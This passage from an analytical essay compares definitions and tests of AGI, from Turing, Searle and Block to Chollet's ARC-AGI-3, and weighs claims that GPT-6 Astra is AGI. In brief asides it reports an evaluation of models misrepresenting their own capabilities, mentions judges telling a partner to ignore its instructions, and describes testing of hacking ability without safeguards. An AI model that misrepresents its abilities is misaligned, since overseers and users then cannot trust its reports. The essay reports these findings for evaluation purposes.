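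Turing imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. The most common reasons for a verdict were about style, such as a typo. Judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its instructions. Those who decided that a partner was human because it didn't know something also tended to be right. The persona probably helped partly by hiding how much the model knew, since a machine that answered every question instantly and correctly would lose the game.

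Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. They don't think simple tricks fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. That is a fair point about imitation, but half of the games had eight messages or fewer, too few to show whether a system can plan a wedding or learn a trade.

Other tests measure practical work instead of imitation. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested the coffee test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house, finds the coffee, mugs and coffee maker by itself, and makes a cup of coffee. A robot built only to make coffee could pass, while a brilliant system without a body would fail. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This is close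 to the economic milestone in OpenAI's charter, but Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a separate machine for each one.

### Is the behaviour we have seen already enough?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth and depth, but not perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest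 is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. In February 2026, they judged that leading language models had already reached the first two tiers.

Chen and colleagues' main argument is that, in fairness, we should judge machines the way we judge other people. We infer people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

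They also argue that intelligence requires neither autonomy nor motor skills. An oracle that answered questions accurately but never started a conversation would still be intelligent, they say, and the physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move. Some philosophers commenting on the philosophy blog Daily Nous were not persuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to what humans can do, so it is odd to call a demand for human physical skills anthropocentric bias. This is a problem with the wording more than with the conclusion, since one can restrict the definition to mental tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. Will Conner raised an objection that is harder to answer, suggesting that general intelligence may require forming new goals when the situation changes. An oracle never does this, so calling it intelligent already assumes that autonomy is unnecessary.

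Several published replies followed. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that benchmarks provide little evidence of this because they isolate narrow skills. On this objection, behaviour is still the right kind of evidence, but benchmarks test the wrong behaviour. They also object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons succeeded even with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

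The main evidence offered for the second objection supports the first. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. Being confident without good evidence is a kind of behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would have detected the difference without anyone looking inside the model.

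Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted AI's early proofs of open problems, arguing that they mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were obscure. That was reasonable for those problems, but it is much harder to maintain now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people, arguing that we don't fully know how human minds produce intelligent behaviour but do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text. Vannacci would therefore call a machine generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No machine could meet this standard, because a machine's behaviour always results from its mechanism. By the same standard, people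 would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. And knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem, just as knowing about natural selection doesn't tell us how somebody plays chess.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument of Chen and colleagues to functionalism, the theory that something counts as a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Functionalism is controversial, but a definition of AGI based on abilities doesn't depend on it, since someone who believes a machine has no mind can still ask whether it can do a lawyer's job.

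The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment on Daily Nous, makes a more careful case for considering what produces the behaviour. He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are seeking the best explanation of that behaviour, so we should use everything we know. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes. On this view, it is fair to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person who gives the same answers.

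### Searle's room and Block's table

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the most famous argument that behaviour is not enough. He imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions about them, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

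The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His opponents can say that his head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the second system knows only that certain squiggles follow others, but his opponents dispute that this is all it knows.

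Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so the room meets any definition of AGI based on abilities, whether or not it understands anything. His argument matters only to people who include understanding as a process criterion.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is about intelligence itself, and it doesn't require machines to think as we do. Block argues that if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour are not intelligent, however good the behaviour is.

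Block imagines a machine that looks up everything it says. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and prints the next line. After each new message, it finds a conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. The machine converses as sensibly as its programmers could, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that all the intelligence involved belongs to the programmers.

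*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper, disputes this reading of the example. It agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. Most critics instead say that nobody could build the machine. If there are 100 plausible choices for each word, a judge's first two messages, at 20 words each, could be written in 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different ways, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

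Maudlin thinks this reply misses the point. He argues that if an unintelligent machine could in principle produce the right behaviour, we can't define intelligence by that behaviour, however large the machine would have to be. He adds that language models prove such a machine can be much smaller than the universe. But here he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

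Maudlin is right about definitions, but the size of the table matters a great deal for evidence. No machine that fits in a building can store an answer to everything, so if it copes with a wide enough range of unexpected questions, it must be working some of the answers out. A short test on familiar questions can't show this, because a machine could have stored all the answers. Evaluators can therefore take the process objection seriously without examining the machine's internals, by testing it in situations nobody could have prepared it for.

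### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the idea of varied situations to its limit in *Universal Intelligence (2007)*. They treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and can be anything of this kind that a computer program could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that the most available is 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives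 simpler environments more weight by halving the weight for every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to find out by acting, and a table of answers prepared for one environment won't help much in the others. The definition also doesn't refer to humans, which suits Legg and Hutter's aim of covering every kind of intelligence.

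They also wanted a definition that could lead to a practical test, but nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding *K*(μ) would require checking whether any shorter program reproduces the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Υ also sums over infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but one never knows how close it is. Their approximation runs an agent on randomly generated programs, with shorter ones more likely, and averages the rewards.

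The weights are a more serious problem, because they would matter even if the calculation were possible. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. A hospital, for example, would take an enormous program to simulate, so running one perfectly would add almost nothing to an agent's score. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a sufficiently odd choice of language can push an agent's score close to the top or bottom of the scale.

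### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards an agent for doing well, regardless of how much its designers built into it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that this is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that one can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough programming or training data, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. A chess program beats everyone at chess because people put a great deal of work into it. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far it has to generalise. In symbols,

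*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)], where the sum is over every curriculum *C*

For each task *T*, θ is the skill level the tester requires, and ω is how much the tester values reaching it. A curriculum *C* is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that the training examples don't supply. *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that was in the system before training. *E* is experience, the amount of relevant information the system received during training.

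Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task where *GD* is 0.5, each by a single curriculum. System A started with little relevant knowledge (*P* = 0.1) and needed few examples (*E* = 0.15), so its fraction is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. System B started with most of the solution (*P* = 0.6) but needed more examples (*E* = 0.4), so its fraction is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. The two systems perform equally well, but on this task A is four times as intelligent as B.

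Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The formula is more useful as a checklist for designing tests. A good test should control for what the test-taker already knows, limit its experience and require it to generalise.

Chen and colleagues reject learning efficiency as a criterion for AGI. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of the chess masters, who have already learned the skill, but a general system will also face tasks it hasn't learned yet. If a new employee needs ten years to learn what colleagues learn in one, the delay matters to the employer even if they would all end up equally good. Efficiency matters less for a system that has already learned nearly everything people will ask of it, and current models come closer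 to that than any person does.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests, and what passing it would prove

In Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2020 the best entry in a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, which is not what Chollet meant by intelligence. Reasoning models have since solved nearly all of those tasks.

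*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can prepare a model for tasks it has never seen by generating huge numbers of similar tasks and training it on the ones it solves. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told that the numbers stood for colours, and takes this as evidence that earlier ARC tasks were in the training data. *PotARCin (2026)* questions whether a model that finds the rule for one grid in the first version of ARC has acquired a skill it can reuse in closely related problems.

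ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys but no instructions. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers tried to control each quantity in the denominator of Chollet's fraction. To equalise priors, they used no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as that objects persist and that things fall. To measure experience, they count the player's actions in the score. To make generalisation necessary, they keep most of the games private, make them differ from the public ones and check that no two games are so alike that one short program could solve both.

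If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

With *h* = 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

The human standard is higher than the slogan "easy for humans" suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two finished it, although six or more finished many of the games. For each level, *h* is based on roughly the middle performer among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect *h*. A system that scores 100% is as efficient as a typical successful player in every game, including some that most people may have failed, so the average person would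 probably score much less.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored between 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on its harness. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it doesn't regard a high score on the test as proof of AGI. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* presents the test as a pointer towards AGI that helps identify what is still missing, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "a moving target" that requires new tests as AI improves.

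The definition justifies this caution. "Any skill" includes speaking Portuguese, nursing and calming an angry customer, whereas the games deliberately exclude language and most knowledge of the world, and last about 20 minutes at most. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because a system that can't learn simple games as people do can't acquire every human skill as efficiently as they do.

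### The artificial scientist

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 overview of the field, defines intelligence in terms of adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist". An ARC-AGI-3 player does science on a small scale, since it has to form hypotheses and choose actions that test them. But a scientist must also decide which questions are worth asking, and may wait years for an answer. If Bennett's phrase means the ability to do professional research, it excludes many generally intelligent humans, because most people are not scientists. It is more plausible if it means the everyday ability to find things out, which a plumber uses to trace a leak.

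Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of the most ambitious kind of science. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is appealing because the testers know the answer, but it isn't in the system's training data. The test controls the system's prior knowledge much more strictly than an exam does, and unlike the ARC games, it concerns a discovery that mattered.

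Hassabis's test would be difficult to run. A single modern physics text in the training data could reveal the answer, and the surviving text from before 1911 may be too little to train a capable model. By 1911 Einstein had already realised that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light. A tester who asked for a theory of gravity based on those ideas would be supplying some of the hardest steps. Failure would also be weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, because almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed. Success would be stunning, but it would show that the system can do one extremely hard thing, so the test is partly a milestone.

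### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

In 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI, a criterion that doesn't rely on any single test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that people could still invent such tasks, though only just.

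The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants that need the same skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from earlier in the year had got it wrong, and a family only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly. They then gave the exam to 18 models, which could not use tools.

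The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get every question in a family right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Kelly and colleagues lean towards the view that the models have the ability but use it unreliably, because nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. But a model can do that by answering only the easiest of the four variants correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries, and 97.5% right all four times. When it fails a question, it nearly always fails it every time, which suggests a small gap in its ability more than random error. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall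 came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Nobody asked them the same question four times or gave them the variants. But they answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time on the first try, so their chance of getting all 16 answers right was at most 90.8%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92%. People and machines also failed at different things. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting a bunch of keys. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. One would expect this kind of failure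 from a system that relies partly on looking things up.

A definition of AGI should therefore specify how often a system has to succeed. The difference between 98% and 100% hardly matters for a single question, but in a job with many steps, such as Marcus and Brundage's proof task with its 20 papers, small chances of failure add up unless the system notices and corrects its mistakes. People make mistakes at work constantly and catch most of them, and a test of separate questions can't measure that ability.

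### What behavioural tests and milestones each miss

A system needs to reach a milestone only once, and how it does so usually doesn't matter. The chemistry program that might win Brundage his bet would fail at a game without instructions, so a behavioural test would reveal how narrow it was. Behavioural tests also show what a system does when the right action is unclear. A milestone of finishing a game wouldn't distinguish a system that took 20 well-chosen moves from one that took 2,000 random ones. Repeating a behavioural test with small changes can also separate a reliable skill from a lucky success.

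But behavioural tests are short. Turing's game lasts five minutes and an ARC-AGI-3 game about 20, so neither can show whether a system would lose track of a project in its third month or let small errors build up until the work was useless. A milestone such as running a profitable business tests this. It also tests whether the system knows enough about the world to do something useful, which the ARC games deliberately leave out. And a milestone still counts if the task was familiar. Testers can rarely be sure that a model has never trained on anything like their puzzles, but a correct proof of a famous conjecture is an achievement whatever the model trained on.

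A tester could combine the two by giving a system an unfamiliar job that lasts for months and recording both how it goes about the work and whether it succeeds. However, each test would take months. Developers would probably also find out what the job was and train their next models for it, so the tester would need a new job each time.

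## Did GPT-6 Astra meet any definition of AGI?

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said he believed AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed three days later. Nobody could have tested the model on a months-long job by then. AGI Society noted that the two men's statements included no definition, test or threshold.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At a press briefing on September 3, Brockman called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." These remarks appear in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority. He gave his own view, "For me personally, I do think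 we're there", but didn't declare on OpenAI's behalf that Astra was AGI.

He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a prediction about how people will use the word. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares the claim to saying that the smartphone era has begun, which was true long before phones could do most of what they do now, and adds that such a claim is hard to falsify.

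Brockman did not define AGI, so reporters supplied definitions, and they chose different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, which also requires autonomy. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used another of OpenAI's definitions, systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system that was smarter than humans but acted only on instructions might meet that definition but not the charter's.

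On September 6 Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier version of the post that said 300,000. Neither number measures what the model can do. TechSpot points out that Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, before Astra, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

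Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, because Nvidia sells AI chips. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Huang was wrong. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most striking result, didn't endorse either claim. It called the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

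### Uneven scores

OpenAI published dozens of results with the launch. These are some of them:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 96.0% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 91.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer, with credit for partly finished tasks | 72.6% |
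| Agents' Last Exam | Computer-based work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many academic subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4% |

Astra may be far better at mathematics than at office work, but the percentages don't establish this, because each test's designers decided how hard to make it. Hardly any human could solve most of the FrontierMath problems, so Astra's 97.6% is far above human level. On AutomationBench, OpenAI compared Astra only with other AI models, so the comparison doesn't show whether 41.4% is above or below human level. Astra failed at most of the AutomationBench tasks, but its score was more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this weakness was shrinking fast.

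The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch page and found that five published figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. None of the verdicts below depends on a difference that small.

### The definitions, one by one

In this table, "untested" means that neither OpenAI's launch page nor ARC Prize's report includes a result that would answer the question. The last three rows list abilities rather than definitions.

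| Definition or ability | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, "Emerging" | At least as capable as the 2023 chatbots that Morris and colleagues put at this level | Met | Nothing |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Very strong in mathematics, science and programming | Untested | Comparison with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
| Score of 100% on ten abilities | No score given | Untested, but almost certainly not met | A full set of scores, especially for long-term memory |
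| DeepMind's profile of ten faculties | No profile given | Untested | Comparison with a large sample of people, and a rule for which profiles qualify |
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not met | Evidence that it outperforms people at most paid work |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | None completed by any AI at the time of the launch, as far as Marcus knew | Not met | Eight of the tasks |
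| Turing test | An older model, GPT-4.5, passed a five-minute version | Untested | A trial with Astra itself |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met for these games, untested for "any skill" | Skills that involve language, other people or months of practice |
| Personalisation | Can keep notes during long coding jobs | Untested | Tests of whether it learns and follows a user's preferences |
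| Social skill | A few examples of asking a user useful questions | Untested | Tests with groups, and with people who want different things |
| Tool use | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 91.5% on BrowseComp | Met for many software tools | Human results, and greater reliability |

Astra therefore met at least one definition, but it was an easy one that chatbots had met three years earlier. The "Competent" level is more interesting because Morris and colleagues place Shane Legg's original definition there, and Astra may well have reached it. But in November Legg, who helped to write the levels, was still estimating the probability that a "minimal AGI" would arrive by various dates, so he evidently wasn't convinced that Astra was one.

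The verdict on the charter is the most open to dispute. Much paid work is physical, and Astra has no body. The verdict is less clear if only work done on a computer counts. The most direct evidence would be GDPval, OpenAI's own test comparing AI with professionals on tasks from many occupations, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, and a system that fails most AutomationBench tasks would need a person to check much of its work. On the evidence published at the launch, "not met" therefore seems right even for computer-based work, though a good GDPval result could have changed that.

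Nobody has calculated Astra's ten-ability score. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks, and Astra would probably lose points on memory between sessions. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it wrote earlier. That should help it through a long job, but a grader would have to decide whether the memory tests' ban on external tools covers the notes. Astra also scored 96.3% at finding particular items in texts of about half a million to a million tokens, but the whole text was in its context window, so the test measures working memory rather than long-term storage.

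Of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, Astra probably came closest to completing the one on converting proofs into a form that a computer can check, since OpenAI used it to do this for a major mathematical result. The task requires success on 20 papers, so one proof is not enough. The ARC-AGI-3 games are small, turn-based puzzles, so results on them do not satisfy the task of learning almost any new video game within hours. On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten.

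### Learning quickly, and learning from a user

With OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize's staff had expected people to keep learning more efficiently than machines, so that even an AI that could finish a game would need much more exploration. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

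Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan changes to two coloured mechanisms. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also acknowledges the gap between its games and such tasks. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect, which is not true of managing a shop.

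This efficiency doesn't extend to money or energy. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, whereas human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed about Astra's launch, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need vast amounts of computing for even the simplest query. By his standard, Astra's result on the games would not be enough.

Personalisation deserves more attention than it got at the launch, because Brockman came close to making it his definition of AGI. In a Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson asked him whether AGI would require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, not whether its memories go into the model's weights or onto a scratchpad. This criterion is sensible and testable, but OpenAI's launch page includes no test of it.

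Brockman offered some evidence that Astra needs less guidance. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions for its models on how to do things at the company. A number of these instructions now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better methods by itself. This suggests greater generality, but a system that can do this may still be poor at learning the methods its users want it to follow.

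There is even less evidence about social skill. OpenAI reports that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and otherwise fills in routine gaps itself. The user and Astra want the same thing in these exchanges, so this behaviour doesn't show whether Astra could settle a dispute between two users.

### Crediting Astra with what other systems did

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had tried to solve it for generations. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence that Astra itself was AGI.

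An argument from mathematics that Astra is an AGI should start with its own results on gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, in a term that had not changed for more than 80 years.

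The error matters because a claim of general intelligence is about one system. If someone filled in the table of verdicts with the best result from any AI, the Turing test result would come from GPT-4.5, the persuasion result from Claude Opus 4.6, and the Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model. The table would look much more complete, but no single system would have all of those abilities. If a company connected the models so that each could call on the others, the combination would be one system and could fairly be credited with all of their results, but customers who bought Astra did not get the internal model.

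AGI Society's own comparison, for example, lists "Prior GPT evidence" in the column for Astra's results on Turing's imitation game. This discloses that the evidence comes from older models, and newer models can usually do what older ones could. But models don't reliably get better at passing for human. GPT-4o did slightly worse at it than a chatbot from the 1960s. OpenAI also reports that, in one evaluation, Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and a model trained to be candid about itself might be worse at pretending to be a person.

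The name "Astra" can refer to more than one system. OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability without its production safeguards, and it scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The released version refuses requests to exploit such flaws. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, not by how people deploy it, so the unrestricted score is the relevant one under their definition. An employer who wants to know what work the product will do needs results from the released version.

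### Do later models change the verdicts?

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. The clearest new evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra is its consistently high performance on *Humanity's First Exam*, which makes it more plausible that the model has reached the "Competent" level. But the exam's questions are short, so the result doesn't establish whether the model can do most jobs, remember a user's preferences or negotiate.

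Most of the verdicts are "untested", and only new kinds of test can change those, not higher scores on the usual benchmarks. The two "not met" verdicts could change sooner. A later model could do well enough across many occupations to make the charter's definition plausible, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage runs until the end of 2027.

Anthropic's models raise a different problem for Brockman and Huang. On OpenAI's launch page, the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. It also led by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two other Claude models beat Astra on the index, including Claude Fable 5, which was older than Fable 5.1. So if Astra was an AGI because of its overall ability, those three models probably were too. Someone could reply that Astra was better at learning unfamiliar games and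 operating computers, but that reply requires choosing a definition of AGI.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of those who disputed the claims would change their minds if they saw the right results. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Marcus expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks. Both are factual predictions, so results could prove them wrong. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", so more evidence could persuade him. Bauschard reports that Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap, and that the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on it.

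Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The results on prime numbers make the first claim hard to accept as a general description. The second is harder to assess. Goertzel would need to explain what he counts as creative if a new bound on the gaps between primes doesn't qualify.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had complete results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that predicting text requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that people can ask a system that has mastered language to do an unlimited range of things. Astra's successes or failures could not refute this, because his claim is about generality rather than level of performance. Bach wants a system that learns better than people do from much less reading,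 so the two could agree on every score in OpenAI's tables and still disagree by years about when AGI arrived.

Marcus's dispute with Forrester, a consultancy, is also mostly about definitions. Forrester says that AGI has arrived and that several of Marcus and Brundage's tasks are closer to superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition before he turned the debate to the tasks. Forrester has a point, because a well-educated adult can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so a system could meet the ten-ability definition and still fail the tasks. But that doesn't make Astra an AGI by the easier definition, since it has no published score there either.

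Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that nobody can judge whether Astra is an AGI because no definition is stable enough. Her objection holds for Brockman's and Huang's claims, which specified no definition, but less so for the ten tasks in Brundage's bet. Their terms are vague in places but clear enough to show that Astra had not won the bet for him.

On the day that Huang announced the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concluded that the two companies interpreted the model differently. But Huang and the chief scientist may not have disagreed, since a person can believe that AGI has arrived and want to slow down for that reason.

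## Is AGI worth defining, and who should decide?

If people can accept that AGI has arrived and still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, it is reasonable to ask whether the term is worth defining. Critics think it isn't, for several reasons.

### A term that suits its sellers

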